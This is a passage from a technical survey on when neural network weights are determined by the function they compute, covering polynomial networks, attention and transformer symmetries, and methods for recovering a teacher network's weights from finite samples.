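$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i,j}T_{kij}\,x_ix_j,\qquad T_{kij}=\sum_n v_{kn}w_{ni}w_{nj}.$$

In the example, $T$ is a $2\times3\times3$ table. Each neuron adds one term to it, the product of the neuron's outgoing weights and two copies of its incoming weights. With activation $t^r$, each term has $r$ copies of the incoming weights, so the tensor has $r+1$ indices. The network's weights are unique exactly when the tensor can be written as a sum of such products in only one way.

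With a single output and $r=2$, the index $k$ has only one value, so the tensor is a matrix. A matrix of rank two or more always splits in many ways, for the same reason that the hidden layer of a linear network can be mixed. Tensors with at least three indices often split in only one way. In 1977, Joseph Kruskal gave a condition for a unique split, based on what is now called the Kruskal rank of a list of vectors. This is the largest $m$ such that every $m$ vectors in the list are linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only that some $m$ of them are. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,2)$ have rank 2, but their Kruskal rank is 1 because the last two are proportional.

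From Kruskal's work, Usevich and colleagues derive a condition on the degree. For a network with $n\ge2$ hidden neurons, at least two inputs and no biases, let $k_{\text{in}}$ be the Kruskal rank of the neurons' incoming weight vectors and $k_{\text{out}}$ that of their outgoing weight vectors. If $k_{\text{in}}\ge2$ and $k_{\text{out}}\ge1$, the weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling whenever

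$$r\ \ge\ \frac{2n-k_{\text{out}}}{k_{\text{in}}-1}.$$

In the 3-2-2 example, all three numbers on the right are 2, so squaring is enough. With one output, $k_{\text{out}}$ is 1 and the bound rises to 3. This is consistent with the failure of $x^2+y^2$ and implies that the weights behind $x^3+y^3$ are unique.

The two Kruskal rank requirements mean that no two neurons have proportional incoming weights and no neuron's outgoing weights are all zero. A network that violates either requirement has a redundant neuron, so both are always necessary. They are also sufficient when $r \ge 2n-1$. At high degrees, the weights of a polynomial network with one hidden layer therefore fail to be unique only when a neuron is redundant, as in a tanh network.

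### From pairs of layers to deep networks

If two adjacent layers of a deep network can change without affecting what they compute together, the deep network is not identifiable either. Usevich and colleagues proved a partial converse, which they call the localization theorem. Let $d_0$ be the number of inputs, $d_1,\dots,d_L$ the widths of the hidden layers and $d_{L+1}$ the number of outputs, again without biases. For each hidden layer $\ell$, consider a small network with one hidden layer of width $d_\ell$, with $d_{\ell+1}$ outputs, and with

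$$m_{\ell-1}=\min(d_0,\dots,d_{\ell-1})$$

inputs. If all these small networks are finitely identifiable for almost all weights, so is the deep one.

The proof adds one layer at a time and tracks the rank of the matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights. This rank is as large as possible when a certain determinant, which is a polynomial in the weights, is nonzero. If the determinant is nonzero for one choice of weights, it is nonzero for almost all, so a single example is enough. Usevich and colleagues choose one in which the last two layers inherit the identifiability of a small network. In this example, information has to pass through the narrowest earlier layer, which is why $m_{\ell-1}$ replaces the actual width $d_{\ell-1}$. ReLU networks have no such theorem, as the earlier example with the always-on third layer showed.

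Random weight vectors have the largest Kruskal rank that their number and length allow. Together with the localization theorem, Kruskal's condition therefore guarantees finite identifiability if all layers before the output have width at least two and

$$r_\ell\ \ge\ \frac{2d_\ell-\min(d_\ell,d_{\ell+1})}{\min(d_\ell,m_{\ell-1})-1}\qquad\text{for every hidden layer }\ell.$$

If the layers never widen and there are at least two outputs, the right side is at most 2, so any degree of 2 or more works. With a single output, the last hidden layer needs degree 3 or more.

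This settled a conjecture that any polynomial network is finitely identifiable if its degrees are at least two and no layer is wider than the one before it. In geometric terms, the set of functions such a network can compute has as many dimensions as there are weights, minus one for each hidden neuron. The 3-2-2 network has 10 weights and 2 hidden neurons, so its set of functions has dimension $10-2=8$. Earlier proofs covered only networks with equal widths or very high degrees. Usevich and colleagues also showed that degree $2d_\ell-1$ in each hidden layer is enough for any widths of at least two. The previous bound grew with the square of the width.

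Encoder-decoder networks narrow to a bottleneck and then widen again. For the widths 100-20-5-20-100, the formula allows squaring in the first two hidden layers but requires degree 5 in the third, since $(40-20)/(5-1)=5$. In general, each hidden layer after a bottleneck of width $d_b$ may have up to $r_\ell(d_b-1)$ neurons.

Stronger theorems on tensors allow somewhat wider layers, with up to $d_b(d_b-1)/2$ neurons for squaring, or 10 in this example. Five numbers have only 15 pairwise products, counting squares, so the squares of 16 or more linear combinations of them are linearly dependent, and the outgoing weights can change without affecting the function. A third hidden layer of 20 squaring neurons is therefore never identifiable after this bottleneck. Widths from 11 to 15 fall between the two bounds.

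Biases can be treated as weights from an extra input that always equals 1. An extra neuron in each hidden layer passes this constant to the next layer, since $1^r=1$. Usevich and colleagues use this construction to extend the result on narrowing networks to networks with biases.

For deep networks, all these results allow a finite number of alternatives. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that there are typically none, but their method cannot show it, and they give an example of special weights that do have an alternative. The two outputs are

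$$(x^2+y^2)^2\quad\text{and}\quad(x^2-y^2)^2.$$

One network squares $x$ and $y$, takes the sum and the difference, and squares again. Another starts by squaring $x+y$ and $x-y$. Half the sum of these squares is $x^2+y^2$ and half the difference is $2xy$, so its second hidden layer computes $(x^2+y^2)^2$ and $4x^2y^2$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $(x^2-y^2)^2$, so both networks compute the same function with different weights. In both, each pair of adjacent layers has unique weights when considered on its own, but the whole network does not.

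### Products of weights in an attention head

Attention layers are the part of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, that combines information from different positions in a text. The input is a list of tokens, which are pieces of text represented by vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of length $d$. One attention head has four matrices $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ (query, key, value and output), each with $d$ rows and $d_h$ columns, where $d_h$ is the head size. Leaving out a constant factor in the scores, it computes

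$$s_{ab}=(Q^{\mathsf T}x_a)\cdot(K^{\mathsf T}x_b)=x_a^{\mathsf T}QK^{\mathsf T}x_b,\qquad p_{ab}=\frac{e^{s_{ab}}}{\sum_c e^{s_{ac}}},\qquad y_a=\sum_b p_{ab}\,OV^{\mathsf T}x_b.$$

The score $s_{ab}$ controls how much token $a$ draws on token $b$. The softmax, the middle formula, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Queries and keys affect the result only through the product $QK^{\mathsf T}$, and values and outputs only through $OV^{\mathsf T}$. We can therefore insert any invertible $d_h\times d_h$ matrices $M$ and $N$:

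$$(QM)(KM^{-\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T}=QK^{\mathsf T},\qquad (ON)(VN^{-\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T}=OV^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each inserted matrix has $d_h^2$ entries, so a head has $2d_h^2$ free directions, or 8,192 for a head size of 64. If the token vectors have length 768, the head has 196,608 weights, and about 4% of its directions are free. Twelve layers of twelve such heads have 1,179,648 free directions. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* reports a matching figure of over 1.1 million for a transformer with 110 million parameters.

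Attention layers usually have several heads and add up their outputs, so the heads can also be reordered. These are the trivial symmetries of attention. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024), Tran, Vo and colleagues proved that a multi-head layer generically has no others. Two layers with the same number of heads compute the same function on token lists of every length exactly when reordering heads and inserting invertible matrices turns one into the other, provided that:

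- the head size is at most $d$;
- every product $QK^{\mathsf T}$ and $OV^{\mathsf T}$ has the largest rank that the head size allows;
- no two heads in a layer have the same $QK^{\mathsf T}$.

Random weights satisfy the last two conditions with probability one.

If two heads have the same $QK^{\mathsf T}$, they assign the same weights to the tokens, so their matrices $OV^{\mathsf T}$ affect the output only through their sum. The rank condition excludes cases like the function $f(x)=abx$ in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026), where the pairs $(a,b)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both give the zero function but no rescaling connects them.

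As with tanh networks with one hidden layer, the main step of the proof is to show linear independence, here of heads with different $QK^{\mathsf T}$. Inputs with only two tokens are not enough to show this. Suppose three heads have $QK^{\mathsf T}$ equal to $A$, $-A$ and $0$, and $OV^{\mathsf T}$ equal to $B$, $B$ and $-2B$. With two tokens, the first two heads assign opposite weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3 against 0.3 and 0.7, so their weights on each token add up to 1. The third head assigns 0.5 to each token and multiplies by $-2B$, so the three outputs sum to zero. With three tokens and scores of 0, 1 and 0 in the first head, the first two heads give the middle token weights of 0.576 and 0.155. These add up to 0.731, but the third head's weight of 1/3 would cancel them only if they added up to 2/3.

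### Shared keys and rotated positions

Many language models use grouped-query attention to save memory. The heads in a group share one key matrix and one value matrix, but each head has its own query and output matrices. Any invertible matrix applied to the shared keys must therefore be undone in the queries of every head in the group. This leaves one pair of invertible matrices that can be chosen freely per group, instead of one pair per head.

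Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved that there is no other freedom near a given parameter if all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product $QK^{\mathsf T}$. The result is local, so it does not describe distant equivalent parameters, such as those with reordered heads. Ordinary multi-head attention is the special case with one head per group. Nguyen and Montúfar use the theorem to find quantities that stay constant during training.

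None of the formulas so far depends on the order of the tokens, so transformers need a way to encode positions. The original transformer added a fixed vector for each position to the token at that position. This shifts the inputs without changing the set of possible inputs, so the layer's symmetries stay the same.

Rotary encodings, which most recent language models use, do change them. They divide the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score between tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ becomes

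$$x_m^{\mathsf T}Q\,R_{m-n}K^{\mathsf T}x_n,$$

where $R_{m-n}$ contains the rotations. An inserted matrix now cancels only if it can move past every $R_{m-n}$. It therefore cannot mix different pairs, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or $d_h$ in total, instead of $d_h^2$. The freedom between values and outputs is unaffected.

In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved that these symmetries and the reordering of heads are again the only ones. The result holds if all four matrices of every head have full rank, the matrices that determine the scores are nonzero at every distance between tokens, and no two heads have the same scores at all distances. The table compares the free directions for a layer with 32 heads of size 128.

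| Attention layer | Between queries and keys | Between values and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Multi-head with rotary encoding | 4,096 | 524,288 |

Tran, Bui and colleagues think rotary encodings are popular partly because their smaller redundancy lets the same number of weights produce a larger class of functions. The class has more dimensions, but it doesn't contain the functions of ordinary full-rank heads, whose scores don't depend on the distance between tokens. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the extra functions are useful. Nguyen and Montúfar's theorem covers grouped-query attention without rotary encodings, but many current models use both.

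### Stacked attention layers

A second attention layer brings a new kind of freedom. Write $V_i$ for the whole value-output matrix of layer $i$, so that $V_1$ changes the coordinates in which the second layer receives its tokens. If $V_1$ changes by an invertible factor, the second layer's matrices can undo the change. The function can therefore determine the scores only in the coordinates of the original input. For a stack of $D$ single-head layers, the quantities to recover are

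$$M_i=(V_{i-1}\cdots V_1)^{\mathsf T}\,Q_iK_i^{\mathsf T}\,(V_{i-1}\cdots V_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L=V_D\cdots V_1.$$

In 2025, Nathan Henry, Giovanni Luca Marchetti and Kathlén Kohn conjectured that the function generically determines all of them, for softmax and for a broad class of similar formulas. Konda (2026) proved this in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* for softmax and every other analytic formula in the class. For softmax, the function determines them whenever $L$ is nonzero and, in each layer before the last, $z^{\mathsf T}M_iz$ is nonzero for some vector $z$. Almost all weights satisfy both conditions.

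The proof starts with identical tokens. A weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so each layer only applies its value matrix, and the output determines $L$. The proof then moves the tokens slightly apart, to $m+\varepsilon z$ and $m-\varepsilon z$. Leaving aside the value matrix, a softmax layer shifts their mean by about $\varepsilon^2(m^{\mathsf T}Mz)\,z$ and changes their offsets from the mean from $\pm\varepsilon z$ to about $\pm\varepsilon^3(z^{\mathsf T}Mz)\,z$.

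If tokens are single numbers and $M=1$, one layer turns the inputs 1.1 and 0.9 into about 1.0110 and 1.0090. After a second layer, they differ by about two billionths. The first layer therefore affects the mean at order $\varepsilon^2$, the second at order $\varepsilon^6$ and the third at order $\varepsilon^{18}$. Konda recovers $M_1$ from the lowest order, subtracts the exact effect of the first layer, recovers $M_2$ from the lowest remaining order, and so on through the stack.

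The argument fails if a layer makes all the tokens equal. When $M_1=0$, for example, every token receives the plain average, and the later layers' scores have no effect because the tokens are identical. For two softmax layers and at least three tokens, this is the only case in which $M_2$ cannot be recovered, provided $L\neq0$. The question remains partly open for deeper stacks with exceptional scores in several layers.

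Even where the theorem applies, the effect of later layers can be too small to measure. Konda scaled all query and key matrices by a small number $t$ and found that the output's sensitivity to them falls like $t$ in the first layer, $t^5$ in the second and $t^{17}$ in the third. In a three-layer test network with 96 weights, 44 directions are exactly redundant and 52 are not. Standard double-precision arithmetic with a common cutoff detected only 40 of the 52 at small scales. A calculation with 120 digits detected the other 12, all in the third layer.

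### Whole transformers

This shrinking is one reason results on pure attention do not carry over directly to transformers, where skip connections can counteract it. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each token has a running sum, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Transformers also alternate attention layers with feedforward layers and normalize the residual stream.

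Skip connections can remove symmetries. In a layer that computes $x+\sigma(Wx)$, swapping two neurons swaps two entries of $\sigma(Wx)$ but not of $x$, and the next layer cannot undo a swap in only one part of the sum. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) proves generic identifiability for polynomial networks with skip connections. But in a transformer's feedforward layer, the skip connection goes around both weight matrices, so the hidden neurons between them can still be reordered.

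RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, allows a symmetry that involves all the layers at once. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating the vector doesn't change this number, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. *ARO* (2026) shows that we can therefore rotate the whole residual stream without changing the network's function, if every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it applies the reverse. With a residual stream of length 768, this adds $768\cdot767/2=294{,}528$ free directions.

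In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, and general rotations do not commute with that step. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) therefore works with reorderings and sign flips of the entries, which do. But the rotated copies remain in the fiber if the matrices applied to the normalized vector are free parameters. These matrices can absorb the scales, leaving every scale equal to 1, and rotations then preserve the network's function again. Models that reuse the input embedding as the output matrix lack some of this freedom.

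LayerNorm, an older form of normalization, first subtracts the mean of the entries. Reordering the entries preserves the mean, but flipping the signs of individual entries does not. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to move the subtraction and the scales into neighboring matrices, which turns the model into an RMSNorm transformer with full rotation symmetry.

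A list of each layer's own symmetries is incomplete because it omits these rotations. Nguyen and Montúfar show that the symmetries of the parts account for those of the whole if the network's function determines the function of each part. Transformers violate this condition because a rotation of the residual stream changes what each layer computes while preserving the function of the whole. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* describes the full model's symmetry group as a product of separate groups, one per layer, which leaves out the rotations because they change all layers together. Tran, Vo and colleagues claim only that the symmetries they list for a transformer block are sufficient for two blocks to compute the same function. Their list omits the positive rescaling of ReLU neurons in the feedforward layer, and their block has no skip connections.

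In June 2026, Tran, Bui and colleagues wrote that they knew of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of deep models. Konda's theorem from October gives a complete description for generic stacks of single-head attention in which every token can attend to every other. It does not cover multiple heads per layer, skip connections, or the masks that stop language models from attending to later tokens. *Finite Probes Suffice* covers stacks of multi-head layers, but it identifies their function rather than their weights, and it leaves out feedforward layers and normalization. It is still not known whether the known symmetries are the only generic ones in a complete transformer.

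## Recovering weights from a finite number of inputs

The theorems so far assume that we know a network's exact output at every input, or at least throughout some region. In practice we have a finite list of outputs, often with rounding errors or noise.

### Hats between the test points

For ReLU networks, the basic obstacle is the narrow hat described earlier, which takes three hidden neurons and fits between the points of any finite list. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, proved that for every fixed width $m\ge2$, no finite list is enough to distinguish all networks with one hidden layer of that width and at least two inputs. Redundant neurons are not the cause, because the theorem covers only irreducible networks. For $m=2$, suppose $c$ is larger than every coordinate of every test point. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-c)$ and twice that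 function are both zero on the whole list, so the list cannot distinguish them.

A finite list of inputs can still be enough to identify one particular network. The earlier example $f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)+4$ has outputs 4, 4, 3, 2, 5 and 10 at the inputs −4, −3, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The average slopes between neighboring inputs are 0, −0.5, −1, 3 and 5. A network with two hidden neurons has at most two bends, so it can produce these five different slopes only if one bend is inside the second interval and the other is inside the fourth. Its three straight pieces have slopes 0, −1 and 5, and they meet at $x=-2$ and $x=1/3$. So every network of this architecture that matches the six outputs computes $f$, and its weights are those of $f$ up to reordering and rescaling.

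We could choose these inputs only because we knew roughly where $f$ bends. Xia and Xu show how to construct tailored lists for irreducible networks with one hidden layer, but an exception is necessary for some networks that contain a neuron and its mirror image. The network $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has unique weights if we know its whole function. As *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* points out, they are not unique if we know the function only on a bounded set. For all $x\ge -B$,

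$$|x| = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+B)+B,$$

and we can choose $B$ large enough to cover any finite list.

### Random inputs and approximate recovery

Hats matter less if we only want to recover the function on most inputs. A hat can go undetected only if it fits in a gap between test points, and with 1,000 random points in an interval, the largest gap is usually less than 1% of the interval's length.

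*Finite Probes Suffice* proves a general version of this for ReLU networks of any depth. Suppose the network has $q$ parameters, $H$ hidden neurons and $L$ layers, counting the output layer, and that its inputs and parameters are bounded. Draw $N$ inputs at random, with

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{6}{\varepsilon}\left(qL\ln\frac{48eL(H+1)}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of the same architecture that matches the target on the whole sample also matches it on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from the same distribution.

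If another network differs from the target on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the probability that the two agree on all $N$ sample points is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. There are infinitely many such networks, but on a given list of points they produce only finitely many patterns of agreement and disagreement with the target. The number of patterns grows only polynomially with the length of the list, because the outputs are piecewise polynomial in the weights. The proof uses the fact that, for large $N$, the probability shrinks faster than the number of patterns grows.

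For a network with one input and three hidden neurons, by the formula, about 141,000 random points are enough to ensure agreement on 99% of inputs with 95% confidence, though far fewer would probably do. The guarantee covers only the function, so a network that matches at all of these points can still have different weights.

### How many points smooth networks need

The problem with hats does not arise for networks with analytic activations. Xia and Xu proved that a single finite list of inputs can distinguish every pair of different functions computed by irreducible tanh or sigmoid networks with one hidden layer of a given width. *Finite Probes Suffice* shows that for networks of any depth with $q$ parameters, almost every choice of $2q+1$ inputs distinguishes all the different functions they compute. The earlier tanh example, with two hidden neurons and seven parameters, therefore needs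 at most 15 inputs. By Sussmann's theorem, the exact outputs at those inputs determine its weights up to reordering and sign flips.

The factor of two arises because we have to compare pairs of networks. A polynomial of degree at most $n$ has $n+1$ coefficients, and its values at $n+1$ points determine it, because the difference between two such polynomials also has degree at most $n$. The difference between two networks depends on $2q$ parameters, $q$ from each network. Each additional input typically removes one dimension from the set of pairs that compute different functions but agree on every input in the list, so no such pairs remain after $2q+1$ inputs. The number cannot be much smaller in general, because for some networks with sine activations, there is an open set of lists of $2q-2$ inputs that all fail to distinguish some pair of different functions.

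Much of the difficulty comes from observing only the final output. If we can also record the output of every hidden neuron, we can undo the activation and solve the linear equations

$$\sigma^{-1}\big(a^{(\ell)}\big)=W^{(\ell)}a^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell)}$$

one layer at a time. For activations like tanh and almost all weights, the number of inputs needed is one more than the width of the widest layer, counting the input layer. A network with layers of 784, 30, 30, 30 and 10 neurons has 25,720 weights and biases. With access to the hidden neurons, 785 inputs are enough to recover them, while the general bound for final outputs is 51,441 inputs.

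### Path products and a rank test

Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction chooses its inputs as it runs. If we have only a fixed sample from a ReLU network, we can instead test whether that sample determines the weights, at least among nearby weights.

The test uses a way of writing the network that *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* develops. For each path from an input to an output, multiply the weights along the path. For each hidden neuron's bias, multiply the bias by the weights along each path from that neuron to an output. The output biases stay as they are. In the example $f$, the paths through the two neurons have products $3\cdot2=6$ and $1\cdot(-1)=-1$, the hidden biases give $-1\cdot2=-2$ and $2\cdot(-1)=-2$, and the output bias is 4. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 1 when the corresponding neuron is on and 0 when it is off, then

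$$f(x)=s_1(6x-2)+s_2(-x-2)+4.$$

Rescaling a neuron leaves all these products unchanged. Conversely, the products and the signs of the weights determine the parameters up to rescaling if every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming and one nonzero outgoing weight.

If no sample point lies exactly on a bend, a small enough change to the weights does not switch any neuron on or off at any sample point, so near the given parameters the outputs on the sample depend linearly on the path products. In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) used this linearity to derive a geometric condition for local identifiability. The path products that a network can have form a smooth curved surface, and the lists of products that reproduce the network's outputs on the sample form a flat space. Apart from degenerate parameters, the weights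 are locally identifiable from the sample exactly when the surface and the flat space meet at only one point nearby.

To get a condition that a computer can check, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues replace the surface with its tangent space:

1. For each hidden neuron, hold the largest outgoing weight fixed. This removes the freedom to rescale.
2. For each input in the sample, calculate the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the remaining parameters, and make them the rows of a matrix.
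3. Calculate the rank of the matrix. If it equals the number of remaining parameters, the weights are locally identifiable.

In the example, fixing the outgoing weights 2 and −1 leaves five parameters, and the row for input $x$ is

$$(2s_1x,\ 2s_1,\ -s_2x,\ -s_2,\ 1).$$

With the inputs −3, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the matrix has rank 5, so the sample passes. Five inputs above $1/3$ give a matrix of rank 2, because the function there is $5x$ and the sample determines only a slope and an intercept. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* considers networks with one hidden layer in which no two neurons have proportional incoming weights and biases. It proves that some list of at most $(d+1)(n+1)$ inputs is enough for local identifiability, where $d$ is the input dimension and $n$ is the number of hidden neurons. For $f$, this bound is 6.

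If the first matrix's rank is too low, a second matrix, which records the active paths at each input, can show that local identifiability fails. The second matrix's rank times the number of outputs is at least the rank of the first. If these two numbers are equal but less than the number of remaining parameters, other weights nearby also fit the sample. If they differ, the test is inconclusive. The second matrix is much harder to handle because it has a column for every path. For the network with layers of 784, 30, 30, 30 and 10 neurons, the first matrix has 25,630 columns and the second has about 21 million. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues left open how to compute the second matrix efficiently.

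Even when a sample passes the test, weights far from the original ones can also fit it. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, a sample with two inputs in each of the three straight pieces passes, but flipping both neurons gives different weights for the same function. The test also starts from known weights, so it can confirm a candidate set of weights but cannot find one.

### Finding a teacher's weights from second derivatives

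Researchers often study recovery using a teacher network whose weights they know. They give only the teacher's outputs to a recovery method, or to a second network called the student, and then compare the recovered weights with the true ones.

Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, considered teachers with $D$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons,

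$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m g(w_j\cdot x+\tau_j),$$

where $g$ is a smooth activation such as tanh, each $w_j$ has length 1 and all outgoing weights are 1. Their method first finds the $w_j$ up to sign, then the signs and the biases $\tau_j$.

The first step uses the matrix of second derivatives,

$$\nabla^2f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m g''(w_j\cdot x+\tau_j)\,w_jw_j^{\mathsf T}.$$

At every input, the matrix of second derivatives is a combination of the same $m$ matrices $w_jw_j^{\mathsf T}$. Fornasier and colleagues estimate the second derivatives at many random inputs from differences between outputs at nearby inputs, and compute the span of the resulting matrices. They then use gradient ascent from many random starting points to search for unit vectors $u$ for which $uu^{\mathsf T}$ lies in this span. If the weights are random and $m$ is not too large, the only such vectors are $w_j$ and $-w_j$.

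The second step estimates the second and third derivatives at $x=0$ in the direction of each recovered vector. Solving linear equations then gives $g''(\tau_j)$ and, up to the unknown sign of $w_j$, $g'''(\tau_j)$. The biases must lie in a range where $g''$ is strictly monotonic, which for tanh is roughly −0.6 to 0.6. In that range $g'''$ does not change sign, so the estimated third derivative gives the sign of $w_j$, and the value of $g''$ determines the bias. Gradient descent on the biases alone then refines them.

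Fornasier and colleagues proved that the method recovers random weights with high probability for large $D$ if $m\log^2m$ is at most a constant times $D^2$. The method needs on the order of $Dm^2\log^2m$ teacher outputs. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only widths proportional to $D$. The theorem assumes noiseless outputs, a known number of neurons, and second derivatives that carry enough information about every neuron. Fornasier and colleagues sketch a possible proof of the last assumption but do not complete it.

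The proof guarantees polynomial running time only for $m$ proportional to $D$. For $m$ between $D$ and $D^2$, the search can stop at false solutions, and the proof does not bound the time needed to find all the true ones. Theoretical evidence also suggests that the problem is hard for typical weights when $m$ is between $D^{3/2}$ and $D^2$. In experiments with tanh, however, the method recovered all weights and biases in all ten repetitions at every size tested, up to $m=\tfrac25D^2$, although less accurately for small $D$ at the largest widths. With 50 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, finding the weights took less than two minutes. Success at $D=50$ does not contradict the evidence of hardness, which concerns how the running time grows with $D$.

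No method based on second derivatives alone can handle many more neurons. Symmetric $50\times50$ matrices form a space of dimension 1,275, and with that many neurons the matrices $w_jw_j^{\mathsf T}$ typically span the whole space, so every vector $u$ passes the test.

For comparison, Fornasier and colleagues trained students of the same architecture with stochastic gradient descent. This worked with few neurons. With 50 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, it failed at every learning rate they tried, even with 50 minutes of training and biases closer to their starting values. But the two approaches used different information, because the students were trained on random inputs while the two-step method used chosen groups of nearby inputs to calculate derivatives.

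Those calculations are sensitive to noise. The experiments used a step of 0.01, so the formula for a second derivative divides differences between outputs by $0.01^2$. An error of one millionth in each output can change the estimate by up to 0.04.

### Recovering a teacher from larger students

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, recover teachers by training, but with students that are wider than the teacher. Their method does not require the teacher's width in advance:

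1. Train several wide students until they reproduce the teacher's outputs almost exactly.
2. Collect the incoming weights of the first-layer neurons from all the students, and group the neurons whose weights are similar.
3. Keep the groups whose neurons recur across many students and closely agree, and replace each group with a single neuron.
4. Use the outputs of the recovered layer as inputs for new students, and repeat the procedure for the next layer.
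5. Adjust all the recovered weights together with further training.

If a student with one hidden layer matches the teacher exactly, it must contain each of the teacher's neurons at least once, up to sign or scale. Its remaining neurons duplicate the teacher's neurons, cancel one another or contribute only simple terms such as constants. The teacher's neurons appear in every such student, but the weights of neurons that cancel vary from one student to another.

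Martinelli and colleagues tested this on 150 small teacher networks designed to be hard to learn. One teacher had four inputs and four hidden neurons, and none of 20 students of the same size reached zero error on it. With students at least twice as wide, the method recovered that teacher to machine precision. Across all 150 teachers, the method recovered 118 using students four times as wide, though seven of the recovered networks had up to four surplus neurons. It did worse on teachers with many hidden neurons per input.

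The method also worked on networks trained to classify images, though less exactly. For a tanh network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the reconstruction had 4% more neurons than the teacher. The average difference in direction between the recovered and true weight vectors corresponds to an angle of about one degree. For a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the reconstruction had 92% more neurons than the teacher. The abstract reports less than 10% extra neurons per layer, but this holds for only 10 of the 15 single-layer reconstructions in the paper's main comparison.

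For ReLU, GELU and softplus, the method recovers each neuron only up to sign and adds a linear function to correct for wrong signs. The teacher's architecture has no such linear function, so the reconstruction can match the teacher's function without having exactly its form.

Martinelli and colleagues also recovered a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, trained on MNIST. Their reconstruction had four surplus neurons in the last hidden layer. They used 50 students with hidden layers three times as wide as the original network's. The original network had a smooth activation, softplus plus a sigmoid, so the result does not show that the method works for deep ReLU networks.

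The inputs don't have to come from the teacher's training data. Images of clothing worked about as well as digits for recovering a network trained on digits. But the students must be trained on the teacher's numerical outputs, not just its predicted class, and must match them very closely. Training to such low error takes a lot of computation, which has kept the experiments small.

### Predicting well without recovering the weights

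A student can also predict the teacher's outputs well without recovering its weights. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Feed-Forward Fully-Connected Deep Networks* (Yang and Honorio, 2020) considers a network with $d$ hidden layers, inputs of length $p$ and weight matrices of rank $r$. It shows that recovering the weights exactly requires at least on the order of $dr\log r+p$ examples. The lower bound for predicting as well as the true weights is smaller, on the order of $r\log r+p$.

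To prove the bounds, Yang and Honorio run a network backwards. They start with a label, 1 or −1, multiply it by a vector, and apply $d$ matrices that each reorder $r$ entries. The result is the average input for that label. There are $r!$ ways to reorder $r$ entries, so there are $(r!)^d$ possible lists of matrices. Each example gives only limited information about which list was used. With ten layers and ten entries, identifying the list takes about 218 bits.

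Because the activation is the identity, the average input depends only on the product of the matrices. This product is one of only $r!$ reorderings, so identifying it takes about 22 bits. The predictor uses only the average input and therefore does not need the individual matrices.

Each goal could require more examples than its lower bound, so the bounds alone don't show that prediction needs fewer examples than recovery. In this model, recovery may even be impossible with any amount of data, because two lists of matrices with the same product can't be distinguished unless the noise in the inputs depends on the individual matrices. The bounds also come from a special linear model, so they don't measure how much the number of examples needed for the two goals differs in typical nonlinear networks.

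In other settings, accurate prediction is impossible without recovering the weights. Fornasier and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this, and a short calculation shows how it can happen. Let the inputs be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let the activation be $h(t)=t^3-3t$. If the teacher is $\sum_i h(w_i\cdot x)$ and the student is $\sum_j h(u_j\cdot x)$, with all weight vectors of length 1, the average squared difference between their outputs is

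$$6\,\Big\|\sum_i w_i\otimes w_i\otimes w_i-\sum_j u_j\otimes u_j\otimes u_j\Big\|^2,$$

where $w\otimes w\otimes w$ is the table of all products of three entries of $w$. An accurate student must therefore have nearly the same tensor as the teacher. If the teacher's tensor splits into such products in only one way, and the splitting is not too sensitive to small errors, the student's weights must be close to the teacher's. With one neuron each, an error of 1% of the variance of the teacher's output allows an angle of only about 3.3 degrees between $w$ and $u$.

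With the quadratic activation $t^2-1$, the same calculation gives

$$2\,\Big\|\sum_i w_iw_i^{\mathsf T}-\sum_j u_ju_j^{\mathsf T}\Big\|^2.$$

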